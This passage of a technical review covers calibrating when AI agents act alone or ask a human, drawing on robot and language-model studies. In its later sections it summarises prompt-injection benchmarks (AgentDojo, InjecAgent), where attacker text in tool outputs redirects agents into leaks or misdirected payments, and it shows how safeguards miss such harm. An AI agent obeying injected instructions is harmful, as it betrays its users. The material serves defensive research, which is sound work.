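|---|---|---|---|
| Worst harm | 10 | 100 | 199 |
| Total harm | 30 | 2,000 | 3,999 |
| Total harm, capped at 200 | 30 | 200 | 399 |

Scoring a task by its worst harm needs the least data, but it counts three double payments the same as one. Capping the total harm is a reasonable compromise. Whether the score is the worst harm, the total or the capped total, a limit of 0.5 points keeps severe harm to at most 0.5% of tasks.

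The task also needs a score to compare with the threshold. Opoku and Banahene give each step a risk score between 0 and 1 and combine them as 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…, so steps with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05 give a task score of 0.32. In one test, they calibrated a question-answering system to a limit of 8% and then made its document search less reliable. When calibration used only confidence in the final answer, the system accepted a failed run in 31.7% of cases. When calibration used the whole run, that rate was close to zero, but the system intervened in 68% of runs instead of 45%.

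Their loss is zero whenever the system intervenes. That works when the intervention comes before anyone has seen the answer, because the answer hasn't yet done any harm. But an office agent may have sent ten emails before anyone stops it, so its loss has to include the harm it has already done.

In KnowNo, Ren and colleagues instead score each calibration task by the lowest confidence the model gave to a correct step, so confidences of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7 give a score of 0.5. In a new task, the robot applies the calibrated cut-off at every step. If the correct step with the lowest confidence stays in its prediction set, all the other correct steps do too. The calibration tasks include only situations in which every earlier action was correct. This is enough for a guarantee that the robot makes no mistake, because until its first mistake it encounters the same kinds of situation. A harm-weighted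 loss also depends on what the agent does after a mistake, which these tasks don't show.

### How a question changes the rest of the task

If the agent hands over the rest of the task the first time it asks for help, a higher threshold never delays the handover, so neither the total nor the worst harm can rise. The company can then record the agent working without interruption and calculate the loss at every threshold from that recording, as Yu and colleagues do. The exception is a task that does harm if left half finished, such as a payroll run that has paid only half the staff.

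Usually, though, the company wants the agent to continue after the helper answers. Suppose the agent is 83% sure on Tuesday that an invoice is genuine, which it is. With a threshold of 0.80, it pays at once and the loss is 0. With a threshold of 0.90, it asks, but the helper is away until Thursday. On Wednesday, the supplier sends a reminder with a copy of the invoice. The agent is 95% sure that the copy is a new invoice and pays it. On Thursday, the helper approves the original request, so the agent pays again and the loss is 10.

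The higher threshold led to more harm even though the helper's answer was right, so the loss is not monotone. The company also can't use a record of the agent working at 0.80 to measure the loss at 0.90, because in that record the supplier never sent a reminder. Each threshold needs its own runs, real or simulated. Learn-then-test can use these runs, but it needs at least 598 tasks at each threshold it certifies. Four thresholds would need at least 2,392 tasks, or 47,840 actions. Fixed-sequence testing can save some of this work, since the company can stop at the first threshold that fails.

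Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, measured how a single calibration can fail when others react to the result. They simulated vehicles that predict one another's movements and keep a safety margin based on past prediction errors. A wider margin changes a vehicle's path and the others react, so the past errors no longer represent the new ones. With three vehicles, margins from one calibration on 1,000 runs failed to cover 40.4% of positions, against a target of 10%. Dividing the 1,000 runs into four rounds and recalibrating after each reduced this to 11.0%, and also retraining the prediction model in each round reduced it to 7.1%. With two vehicles, the single calibration was too cautious. Its margins failed to cover only 0.3% of positions, against a target of 15%, and the vehicles sometimes blocked each other.

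Repeated calibration converges if each adjustment causes a smaller one in the next round. For example, raising the threshold by 0.10 might change the agent's work so that the next calibration raises it by 0.05, and the one after by 0.025. If the adjustments grow instead, the threshold may never converge. In the three-vehicle simulation, the version without retraining began to drift again when Binny and Dixit ran it for longer. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that such a convergence result does not guarantee coverage after each update. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) aims to control risk throughout the process when predictions influence their own outcomes, and tests its method on credit default.

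Another approach is to bound the effect of a change in behaviour. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) assumes a known limit on how far the error score can rise when one controller replaces another, and adds that limit as a margin. The assumption is plausible for a vehicle whose new controller steers slightly differently. For the office agent, one late reply turned a loss of 0 into a loss of 10, so any valid margin would have to be large.

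### How much a changed environment can add

An agent's surroundings may change even if its behaviour doesn't. The total variation distance, d, measures this as the largest change in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. If d is 0.01, no event's probability has changed by more than one percentage point.

For a loss between 0 and B, the expected value is the area under the curve of the probability that the loss exceeds t:

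E[L] = ∫ P(L > t) dt, for t from 0 to B.

The change in conditions alters this probability by at most d at every t, so it alters the expected loss by at most Bd. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, prove this as a lemma. The inequality applies to whatever threshold a calibration set produces, as long as the new case is independent of that set. Averaging over calibration sets then gives

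E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ α + Bd.

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) derives the same result for a yes-or-no loss, where B is 1. The office agent's B is 100, so a distance of 0.01 can add 1 point of risk, which is twice the limit of 0.5. At worst, the total risk could reach 1.5. This would happen if one case in 100 went from harmless to severely harmful.

The company could allow for some change by calibrating to a limit of α − Bd. With d at 0.002, the limit falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and 0.90 becomes the lowest of the four thresholds that passes. With d at 0.005, the limit falls to zero.

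The distance d between the old and new distributions is hard to know. A new invoice layout may make every invoice look different without affecting the agent. The act-or-ask loss depends only on the agent's confidence and the harm of its proposal, and the distance between the old and new distributions of these two numbers is never larger than the distance between the distributions of complete cases. But estimating this distance requires labelled cases from the new conditions, and a company with enough of them can use them to recalibrate.

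### What simulations can support

A simulated office differs from the real one, so the same bound applies. Calibration limits the simulated risk, but the real risk may be higher by as much as Bd. To keep Bd below 0.1 points, d must be below 0.001. If the simulation contains no forged invoices, the company would need about 3,000 real cases without a forged invoice to be 95% confident that forged invoices make up less than 0.1% of its work.

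Some parts of an office are easy to simulate. A copy of the file system, for example, responds to a deletion just as the original would. Other parts have to be guessed, such as whether a supplier will send a reminder or how carefully a tired helper will read a request. Severe harm in a realistic simulation is good evidence that the agent could do the same in practice, but the absence of severe harm is much weaker evidence of safety, because the simulation may lack the situations that cause it.

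With learn-then-test, the company can use a simulation to choose the order in which to test the thresholds, then certify them on real tasks. If the simulation is misleading, the tests are more likely to fail, but the guarantee still holds. Testing on real tasks exposes the company to harm. A person could block dangerous actions during the test, but then the company wouldn't learn what those actions would have led to.

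### New tools, new models and attackers

A new tool can change B as well as d. If the office agent becomes able to sign contracts, it might cause 1,000 points of harm, and a margin based on a maximum of 100 would no longer cover the worst case. The company should recalibrate before it lets the agent use such a tool alone.

A model update can change every confidence score. Suppose a new model makes the same proposals as the old one but is 0.05 more confident in each. A threshold of 0.85 now lets through every proposal that used to score above 0.80, and the total harm in the 1,000 calibration cases rises from 341 to 500 points. The company can avoid this by running the calibration cases through the new model before release and labelling any proposals that differ.

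Overall accuracy is a poor check on whether an old threshold still works. Li took classifiers trained and calibrated on one set of network traffic and ran them on another. In all 12 tests, the prediction sets never contained the correct answer, even though the model's top answer was right up to 78% of the time. Nearly all the sets were empty, a warning sign that is visible without labels. An office agent that lost confidence like this would constantly ask for help, but one that became overconfident would show no such sign.

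Attackers are harder to handle because they adapt their cases to the agent. If a forged invoice works once, the fraudster can send 50 more. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) includes episodes with injected malicious instructions in its calibration data and sets a separate threshold for each role that a piece of information plays in a tool call. For example, a payment's recipient and its reference text could have different thresholds. The guarantee requires exchangeability within each role, so it may fail for a new kind of attack.

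In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrate on the highest loss that any permitted manipulation of a case could cause. The loss stays monotone, and the guarantee holds whichever of those manipulations the attacker picks. This works well if the designer can define the manipulations precisely, as with small changes to the pixels of an image. For emails, the company could test 50 rewritten versions of each calibration invoice, but the guarantee would not cover other versions that the fraudster might write.

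### Giving old cases different weights

If the mix of cases has changed in a known way, the company can reweight its calibration set. Each old case i gets a weight wᵢ, equal to how much more common its kind has become. For a new case with weight w, Angelopoulos and colleagues choose the lowest threshold for which

(w₁L₁(λ) + … + wₙLₙ(λ) + wB)/(w₁ + … + wₙ + w) ≤ α.

Suppose payments made up 10% of the office's calibration cases but now make up 30% of new cases. Each calibration payment gets a weight of 0.3/0.1 = 3, and every other calibration case gets 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78. If payments caused 120 of the 341 points of harm at a threshold of 0.85, the weighted total is 3 × 120 + 0.78 × 221 ≈ 532. The rule gives (532 + 300)/1,003 ≈ 0.83 for a new payment and about 0.61 for any other new case, so the threshold of 0.85 no longer passes for either.

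Reweighting also makes the data less informative. Opoku and Banahene measure this with the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², which is about 692 for these 1,000 cases. Aldirawi and colleagues note that large weights may require a larger calibration set. If a kind of case never occurred in the old conditions, no finite weight can make up for its absence.

The method assumes that cases of the same kind are as dangerous as before. This is reasonable if the company has only taken on more suppliers, but not if fraudsters have learned to write better invoices, because an invoice that looks the same is now more likely to be forged. The method also needs accurate weights. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026), which keeps its guarantee valid while calibration data accumulate, assumes the weights are known. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest estimating them with a classifier that separates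 old cases from new ones, but leave a full study to future work.

When the change comes from the agent itself, the designer can calculate the weights. *Conformal Policy Control* starts with a safe version of an agent and compares how likely the safe and new versions are to take each recorded action. Suppose the safe version pays one kind of doubtful invoice 10% of the time and asks otherwise, while the new version pays 60% of the time. Each recorded payment gets a weight of 6. The method caps this ratio at a calibrated level and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With a cap of 2, the agent would pay a third of these invoices.

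Reweighting past records requires a safe version of the agent to start from, action probabilities that the designer can compute, and a stable mix of requests. The safe version must also have some chance of taking any action the new one might take. An office agent with a fixed threshold always asks about doubtful invoices, so its records contain no payments of doubtful invoices to reweight. To get them, the company would have to let the agent pay some of these invoices at random.

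### Allowing for unknown drift

Non-exchangeable conformal risk control, the method of Farinhas and colleagues, does not need to know how conditions have changed. The designer fixes a weight between 0 and 1 for each old case in advance, usually a higher one for recent cases. If the weights add up to N, the rule is

(w₁L₁(λ) + … + wₙLₙ(λ) + B)/(N + 1) ≤ α,

and the expected loss is at most

α + B(w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ)/(N + 1).

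Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the original sequence of cases and the same sequence with old case i and the new case swapped. The monotone loss must lie between 0 and B. If the cases are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the usual guarantee holds. Otherwise the extra term is typically unknown, so the company can't calculate its risk from the formula.

Large severity weights make it hard to discount old cases quickly. In an experiment on a time series, Farinhas and colleagues multiplied a case's weight by 0.99 for each step into the past. Those weights add up to at most 99. For the office agent, B/(N + 1) would then be at least 100/100 = 1, so no threshold below the maximum could meet the limit of 0.5. To meet it, the factor would have to be at least 0.995, even if the agent did no harm.

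With a factor of 0.999 and a long record, the agent can act alone, but its calibration relies on cases that average about 1,000 steps old. If the cases are independent and drift steadily, the formula guarantees an extra risk below 0.1 points only if the total variation distance grows by no more than about 0.0005 per 1,000 cases. A single new type of fraud could easily make it grow faster.

Opoku and Banahene try to use data to estimate the effect of drift. They give more weight to past runs that resemble the current ones, then calculate a margin for the extra risk that the remaining differences could cause. When they tested this on a stream in which search and tools had become less reliable, the median margin was 0.675 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the actual risk was 0.003. They recommend using the margin as a warning that the calibration data have become less relevant.

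### Adjusting the threshold as results come in

Online methods keep changing the threshold during use. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, continually re-estimate a single parameter and achieve the desired rate of coverage over long periods, however the data change. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the idea to the loss from decisions. In the office agent's terms, their rule after case t is

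λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(Lₜ − α),

where η sets the speed of adjustment. Harm raises the threshold, and a case without harm lowers it slightly.

The guarantee comes from adding up the updates. After T cases,

average loss = α + (λ_{T+1} − λ₁)/(ηT).

Once the threshold reaches 1, the agent always asks and does no harm, so the threshold falls again. It can therefore overshoot 1 by at most one update, and the last term shrinks towards zero as T grows. The argument holds without exchangeability, even if an adversary picks the cases, but it requires a safe setting. Lekeufack and colleagues allow that setting some time to take effect, since even a cautious robot cannot always change course at once.

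Suppose the office agent starts at a threshold of 0.85 with η = 0.001. A severe harm raises the threshold by 0.001 × 99.5 = 0.0995, to almost 0.95. Each case without harm lowers it by 0.0005, so it returns to 0.85 after 199 such cases. Over the first 10,000 cases, the guarantee allows an average loss of about 0.525 points, which could mean 52 severe harms, such as leaks of medical records.

Adjusting the threshold after mistakes works well when they are small and reversible, because the agent gets frequent feedback and someone can fix what went wrong. For irreversible harm, the adjustment comes too late. Raising the threshold after the agent has deleted the only copy of the accounts doesn't bring them back, and a good long-run average doesn't help a company that has already gone bankrupt.

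Lekeufack and colleagues' robot experiment shows that meeting an average safety target does not rule out a collision. A simulated robot had to cross a square full of recorded pedestrians while keeping an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest one. At the slowest adjustment speed, its average distance was 3.3 metres, but it still collided with someone. At three faster adjustment speeds, it reached its goal without a collision.

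The rule can even push a careful agent towards harm. After 1,000 cases without harm, the office agent's threshold would have fallen by 0.5, and it would keep falling until the agent caused harm. The company can prevent this by not letting the online rule lower the threshold below a floor, such as the threshold it calibrated for severe harm. The upper bound on average loss still holds, because the floor can only raise the threshold above the rule's value.

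Late discoveries cause a similar problem. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) describes conformal decision theory as a setting in which the agent observes the truth after a delay. If the company discovers a leak 500 cases later, the online rule may already have lowered the threshold by 0.25. If nobody discovers it, the leak counts as a success.

The rule also accounts for an action's harm only if the agent takes the action. When the agent asks whether to pay a fraudster and the helper refuses, the loss is 0 and the threshold falls, just as it would after an unneeded request. The company can recover the missing information about harm by labelling what each refused or approved proposal would have done. If the agent handles single actions, the company then knows the loss at every threshold for recent cases and can recalibrate on them without waiting for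 severe harm.

An alarm based on harm has the same delay. Opoku and Banahene describe one that multiplies evidence over time and has a false-alarm probability of at most δ, however often anyone checks it. In an office, the alarm might compare a severe-harm frequency of 5% with the accepted 0.5%. Each severe harm would multiply the evidence by 10 and each other case by about 0.955, and with δ = 0.05 the alarm would sound when the evidence reached 20. That would take at least two severe harms, and two would be enough only if both occurred within the first 36 cases. Changes in the agent's confidence scores, or a sudden rise in requests to pay new accounts, can warn the company before anyone has lost money.

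## What tests on robots and language-model agents have found

A calibrated agent can work badly in practice even if the proof behind it is valid. The code may contain a mistake, the labels may be wrong, and an agent can meet almost any limit on harm by asking for help nearly every time. Since 2023, researchers have tested calibrated agents on robots, phones and simulated office tools. Most of these researchers calibrated a yes-or-no loss.

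### Early trials on robots

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo in 2023 with 400 calibration scenarios and miscoverage as the loss. In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls in response to vague instructions, such as a request to move "a few blocks". The limit on failures was 15%. Over 200 trials per method in each of three settings, KnowNo came closer to that limit overall than the five rules they compared it with. One of those rules relied on asking the language model whether it was certain, so the designer could not set a failure rate.

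On real robots, the main comparison was between KnowNo and Simple Set, which adds options, starting with the one the model is most confident in, until their confidences total a chosen level. Simple Set therefore treats the model's confidences as accurate. In one task, an arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, with a goal of succeeding in 75% of trials. With its level set to 75%, Simple Set asked for help at 87% of steps, while KnowNo asked at 58%. To make the comparison fair, Ren and colleagues lowered Simple Set's level until it failed as often as KnowNo, then measured how often each asked for help.

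Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, applied learn-then-test to the same kind of problem. Their method, RCIP, predicts what a person may want, plans an action for each possibility and asks only if the actions differ. For example, if the person may have meant "vegetables" or "produce" and both go in the same bin, the robot doesn't ask. RCIP calibrates the confidence threshold together with the model's temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the model spreads its confidence across the possibilities. Lidard and colleagues tested 2,000 thresholds and five temperatures on 400 calibration cases, with δ at 1%.

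Each cell in the table gives the share of runs with a planning error, followed by the share in which the robot asked for help. The first two rows come from Ren and colleagues and the others from Lidard and colleagues.

| Task | Error limit | Never ask | Simple Set | KnowNo | RCIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | 25% | 59%, 0% | 24%, 100% | 24%, 92% | – |
| Kitchen jobs | 15% | 38%, 0% | 13%, 81% | 13%, 67% | – |
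| Driving through narrow hallways (simulated) | 15% | 41%, 0% | 14%, 54% | 13%, 58% | 14%, 27% |
| Moving around a house with a person (simulated) | 15% | 39%, 0% | 14%, 56% | 12%, 58% | 14%, 0% |
| Sorting household objects | 25% | 42%, 0% | 24%, 100% | 25%, 98% | 24%, 87% |
| Sorting with two arms | 25% | 60%, 0% | 25%, 95% | 25%, 93% | 25%, 85% |

KnowNo and RCIP stayed within the limit in every row, but the hardware trials are a weak test of this. Ren and colleagues ran 50 food-sorting trials and recorded 12 failures, which is compatible with a true failure rate between about 13% and 38%.

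RCIP asked less often than KnowNo in all four tasks they shared, though the size of the advantage is uncertain. In the simulated house, RCIP almost never asked and still made a planning error in only 14% of runs. The baseline that never asked and always acted on its best guess failed in 39%. The difference is hard to explain by a better threshold alone. In the two-arm task, a rule that asked whenever the model's confidences were spread widely succeeded in 94% of runs and asked in 88%, while RCIP succeeded in 75% and asked in 85%. Asking in three more runs per 100 would be worthwhile for 19 more successes, but a comparison at a fixed error limit doesn't show this.

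Improving the predictor can reduce requests for help far more than improving the threshold. When Lidard and colleagues improved the model that predicted which hallway the other driver would take, RCIP's help rate fell from 27% to 4% and then to zero, while its error rate never rose above 14%.

They also show that in jobs with several steps, the error limit has to be added to the help limit, because a wrong action may lead the robot into situations that the calibration cases didn't include. To keep requests to 40% of runs when errors may reach 15%, the designer has to calibrate the help rate to 25%.

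None of these trials graded errors by harm. Errors were frequent enough to test limits of 15% and 25%, but the success rates don't show how many errors were dangerous.

### Language models that hand over to a guardian

Researchers working on text also began to control measures other than the error rate. In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023) choose a prompt by calculating upper bounds on several measures of risk. They point out that a prompt with good average results can still produce unexpectedly poor responses for the worst-off users. They apply the method to open-ended chat, summaries of medical questions and code generation. It selects a prompt before deployment and doesn't decide when to ask for help, so it has no help rate to compare.

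*Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) comes closer to a test of graded harm. Its dataset pairs each prompt with two replies, and annotators had rated the severity of each reply from 0 to 3. The experiment used the 3,552 prompts whose more helpful reply was not the safer one. GPT-4.1 scored both replies for helpfulness. If one scored far enough above the other, the system chose it. Otherwise, the system passed the decision to a guardian, a rule that used the severity labels to always choose the less severe reply. This rule stood in for a human judge who never makes a mistake.

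The reported loss is the number of severity levels by which the chosen reply exceeds the safer one. Each figure is an average over 30 random splits, with 500 prompts for calibration and 500 for testing:

| Limit on the loss | Measured loss | Handed to the guardian | More helpful reply chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hand over | 0.676 | 0% | 52% |
| 0.60 | 0.571 | 19% | 48% |
| 0.50 | 0.482 | 36% | 44% |
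| 0.40 | 0.379 | 52% | 39% |
| 0.30 | 0.245 | 72% | 33% |
| 0.20 | 0.161 | 82% | 27% |
| 0.10 | 0.080 | 92% | 21% |

The average loss across splits met every limit, though individual splits often exceeded it, as the theory allows. With a limit of 0.50, the standard deviation between splits was 0.053, so more than a third of them probably exceeded the limit. At the same average severity, the system chose the more helpful reply one to four percentage points more often than a system that handed over at random.

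The calibration itself may not have used the severity grades. The paper defines the guardian's score as 1 for the less severe reply and 0 for the other, which would make the calibration loss yes-or-no. A limit on that loss would not guarantee a limit on average severity. The labels also seem inconsistent. The guardian chose the more helpful reply for 15.6% of prompts, although the selection should have excluded prompts where the safer reply was also the more helpful one. For these prompts, the annotators' judgement of which reply was safer must have contradicted their severity grades.

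Harmful replies were common in this data set, so the experiment tests the average loss reasonably well, but it doesn't test rare severe harm because the average doesn't show how severity was distributed. A measured loss of 0.245 could mean that the chosen reply was one level worse in 24.5% of cases or three levels worse in about 8%.

The same paper applied a yes-or-no loss to general-knowledge questions, with a small model that could hand questions over to a larger one. It used 400 questions for calibration and allowed accuracy to fall up to ten percentage points below the larger model's. Accuracy fell 6.7 points, and the larger model handled 62% of the questions. With a looser limit of 25 points, random handovers at the same cost were slightly more accurate than calibrated ones.

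### Agents that use phones and software tools

Feng and colleagues calibrated their phone safeguard to let harmful actions through in at most 5% of cases. In a test with 1,075 cases, it stopped 108 actions (10.05%) and let through 26 harmful ones (2.42%). The calibration rule would have accepted up to 52 harmful actions, twice as many as got through. One possible reason for the gap is that many harmful actions had nearly the same risk score.

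Feng and colleagues compared their calibrated threshold with fixed ones. A fixed threshold of 0.9 stopped 118 actions and let through 20 harmful ones, while the calibrated threshold of 0.952 stopped 108 and let through 26 harmful ones. Whether stopping ten fewer actions justifies letting through six more harmful ones depends on how harmful those six were, which a yes-or-no loss doesn't measure. The paper also describes the 1,075 cases as both a calibration pool and a holdout set, so the harm rate may come from the same cases that determined the threshold.

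Their separate benchmark, Phone-Harm, could be used to test a loss weighted by severity, because its 150 harmful tasks are divided equally into medium, high and critical risk. However, the current loss gives all three levels the same weight. On these tasks, the safeguard let the agent carry out harmful actions in 4.37% of steps, compared with 24.37% for a gate based on fixed rules. On 150 ordinary tasks, it interrupted only 0.42% of steps.

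Yu and colleagues tested their safeguard in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which emails and other tool outputs may contain an attacker's instructions. They recorded 984 episodes, each a complete task, with each of two language models, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-14B. An episode's loss is 1 if it includes any of the declared harms. They randomly split the episodes 200 times into 492 for calibration and 492 for testing. The table shows average results for a version that scores each action using a random selection of earlier records. This version performed about as well as their main method, which selects records connected to the proposed action.

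| Model | Limit | Episodes with harm | Episodes stopped | Tasks completed without handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | None | 13.3% | 0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 10% | 7.7% | 33.2% | 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 5% | 3.5% | 51.5% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 97.7% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 | 20% | 15.9% | 32.0% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3 | 10% | 8.5% | 53.5% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3 | 5% | 4.1% | 99.2% | 0.2% |

The average harm rate met every limit, but the strict limits left the agent almost nothing to do alone. With Qwen3 and a limit of 5%, the safeguard stopped 99.2% of episodes, yet 4.1% of all episodes still included harm. So in most of the harmful episodes, the safeguard stopped the agent only after it had done harm.

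Yu and colleagues also calibrated a limit on the average share of harmful steps instead of harmful episodes. With a 5% limit for Qwen2.5, the measured share of harmful steps was 2.7%, but 13.3% of episodes included harm, the same as without a safeguard. A single harmful step in a long episode hardly affects the share of harmful steps, so a company that reports only that share could present a safeguard as a success even if it didn't reduce the number of harmful episodes.

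In a second experiment, better information prevented unneeded stops. Yu and colleagues built 80 episodes in which an agent leaked private data and 240 similar ones in which it did not. With a limit of 10%, every version of the safeguard blocked all the leaks in the test episodes. The version given only the proposed action also stopped two thirds of the harmless episodes, and the version given the full history stopped one third. The main method, which traced where the data had come from, stopped none.

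AgentDojo contains deliberate attacks, so harm was frequent enough to test limits of 5% or 10%. But nobody has independently checked the program that records harm, so the share of harm it misses is unknown.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* shows how an overall limit on violations can hide the most dangerous failures. A violation occurs when untrusted text changes a field of a tool call, such as the recipient of a payment, and the system lets the change through. On the InjecAgent benchmark, calibration with an overall limit of 10% produced violations in only 2.9% of fields. The system still let through every attacked field that set where an action was directed, but the many harmless fields kept the average low.

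The paper calibrated four kinds of combined loss, aiming to keep violations in the target fields below 1%. All four, including one that weighted fields by risk, failed on at least one of the six language models, either by exceeding 1% or by leaving almost no useful work. The worst violation rate was 21.2%. Separate thresholds for each kind of field kept violations between 0% and 0.3% but considerably reduced useful work. This supports setting a separate limit on severe harm, although the comparison used a score computed with access to the attacker's text, which a real safeguard would not have.

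Even separate thresholds could not protect passwords and other credentials, the rarest fields, because each split had at most 22 of them for calibration. The strictest limit that calibration could support for them averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model, so the experiment could not test a 1% limit on the fields where a violation might do the most damage.

### Graded harm in a simulation

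None of these studies calibrated a loss based on how much harm an action does and then tested it on a real tool-using agent. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) calibrated such a loss in *CASEL*, but only in a simulation. Each simulated action has a probability of failing and a consequence between 0 and 1, and the loss equals that consequence if the action fails. The agent can act directly, verify the action first, try it in an isolated copy of the system or ask a person to approve it.

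They first compared rules for choosing which actions to check, without a calibrated limit on harm. They ran the simulation 20 times, with 6,000 test tasks of 20 actions each. All the rules that checked anything used the same amount of computation. They counted a failure as a major harm if its consequence was at least 0.45.

| Rule | Tasks with a major harm | Average harm per task | Actions sent for approval |
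|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.8% | 0.428 | 0% |
| Check the least certain actions | 14.8% | 0.184 | 6.9% |
| Check those with the worst consequences | 4.4% | 0.136 | 13.8% |
| Check those with the highest expected harm | 5.8% | 0.120 | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.0% | 0.123 | 8.7% |

CASEL chooses the option with the lowest total of remaining expected harm and the costs of computing and a person's time. It halved the share of tasks with a major harm compared with checking the least certain actions, and sent slightly more actions for approval. Checking the actions with the highest expected harm was a little safer than CASEL but needed about 65 more approvals for each additional task it saved from major harm, so which rule is better depends on how much an approval costs.

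Setting a budget for the total risk of a task raised the share of tasks with a major harm from 7.0% to 11.8% with the same amount of computing. Late in the task, once the agent had used up its budget, it sent even low-risk actions for checks, which left less computing for dangerous ones.

In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues calibrated a limit on the average loss among actions the agent took directly. They used one action from each of 40,000 simulated tasks, 20 possible thresholds and a δ of 10%. With a limit of 0.014, the agent acted directly in 62% of cases and its true average loss was 0.0035, a quarter of the limit. The method could not certify any threshold for limits below 0.014, again because of the weakness of the plain Hoeffding inequality. With the same average loss and number of cases, the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value could have certified a limit of about 0.005.

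The simulation produced enough major harms to test the rules on them. But the results depend on how well each check works, which the designers assumed rather than measured. They assumed that a person's approval removes 96% of failures. In the studies of real people described earlier, helpers let through 40% to 86% of the unauthorised actions, defects or dangerous commands they faced. The robot trials and *Conformal Arbitrage* assumed a helper who never makes a mistake. Their measured risks therefore leave out harm from the helper's mistakes, which could be larger than the rest.

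### How to audit a calibrated agent

A company can avoid most of these problems with a fixed procedure:

1. Fix the model, tools, confidence score, severity weights and calibration rule before looking at any test results.
2. Calibrate on one set of tasks and measure the loss on fresh tasks that nobody has used for training, tuning or calibration.
3. Pool the tasks, split them at random a few hundred times and repeat the calibration for each split.
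4. Count the harms in each severity class separately, and calculate an upper confidence limit for severe harm.
5. Report the help rate and the share of unneeded requests beside the risk.
6. Recalibrate and repeat the audit after any change of model or tools.

The test on fresh tasks needs to be large. At a threshold of 0.85, the office agent's average loss was 0.34 points in 1,000 cases. If the company tested it on 1,000 fresh cases with the same mix of harms, the 95% margin of error would be roughly 0.28 points. The margin is this wide because two severe harms account for more than half of the total loss. The measured loss could easily exceed the limit of 0.5 even if the true risk were 0.34. The company would need about 8,000 cases to reduce the margin to 0.1 points.

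Random splits mainly test the software. Randomly shuffling a fixed collection of tasks makes the calibration and test tasks exchangeable. Yu and colleagues prove that conformal risk control then keeps the expected test loss within the limit for any such collection. If the average over many splits is clearly above the limit, the implementation has a fault, such as a loss that isn't monotone. A good result doesn't show that future tasks will resemble those in the collection.

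The threshold also depends on which cases happen to be used for calibration. With a limit of 5% for Qwen2.5, Yu and colleagues' main method selected thresholds from 0.44 to 0.72 across the splits. All the actions from one task, and from near-copies of it, should stay on the same side of a split. Otherwise, the test set contains cases that are effectively already in the calibration set. Using 200 splits of the same tasks also doesn't provide 200 times as much evidence, since a rare kind of fraud that is missing from the pool is missing from every split.

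Counting severe harms separately gives only a rough estimate of their rate when few occur. Two in 1,000 fresh cases give a frequency of 0.2%, but the 95% upper confidence limit is about 0.63%. Planted cases can provide more information. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* expresses the overall violation rate as the share of cases attacked multiplied by the violation rate among those cases. Suppose the office agent faces 100 realistic forged invoices and pays none of them. The company can then be 95% confident that the agent would pay fewer than 3% of such invoices. If one case in 500 is a forged invoice, that limits severe harm from this cause to about 0.006% of cases. The company would need around 50,000 ordinary cases to get the same assurance. The calculation fails if forgeries become more common than assumed or more skilful than the planted ones, so the company should report the rate among planted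 cases separately and keep it out of the ordinary average.

The help rate should also be compared with a baseline of asking at random equally often. Suppose the office agent would do an average of 2 points of harm per case if it never asked for help. Asking a perfect helper about a random 32% of cases would lower that average to 1.36. The calibrated threshold of 0.85 produces the same number of requests and an average loss of 0.34. The difference between the two averages shows how much the confidence score contributes. If the difference were small, the company would need a better score, because no threshold could make good use of this one.

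Recalibration matters even when a new model looks similar to the old one. With a limit of 5%, Yu and colleagues' main method chose a median threshold of 0.58 for Qwen2.5 and 0.25 for Qwen3. Qwen3's median threshold was 0.58 at a limit of 10%, so keeping Qwen2.5's threshold after switching to Qwen3 could have allowed about twice the intended harm. Recalibration can also show that a new model isn't worth using. When Ren and colleagues recalibrated KnowNo for GPT-3.5, it still met its target of 85% success, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

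If the risk rises after a change, separate scores for each stage can help find the cause. Opoku and Banahene keep such scores for document search, tool use and the final answer. Before release, the company should check that the running agent makes the same decisions as the replay used for calibration. Yu and colleagues did this for 64 episodes, and all 135 decisions matched.
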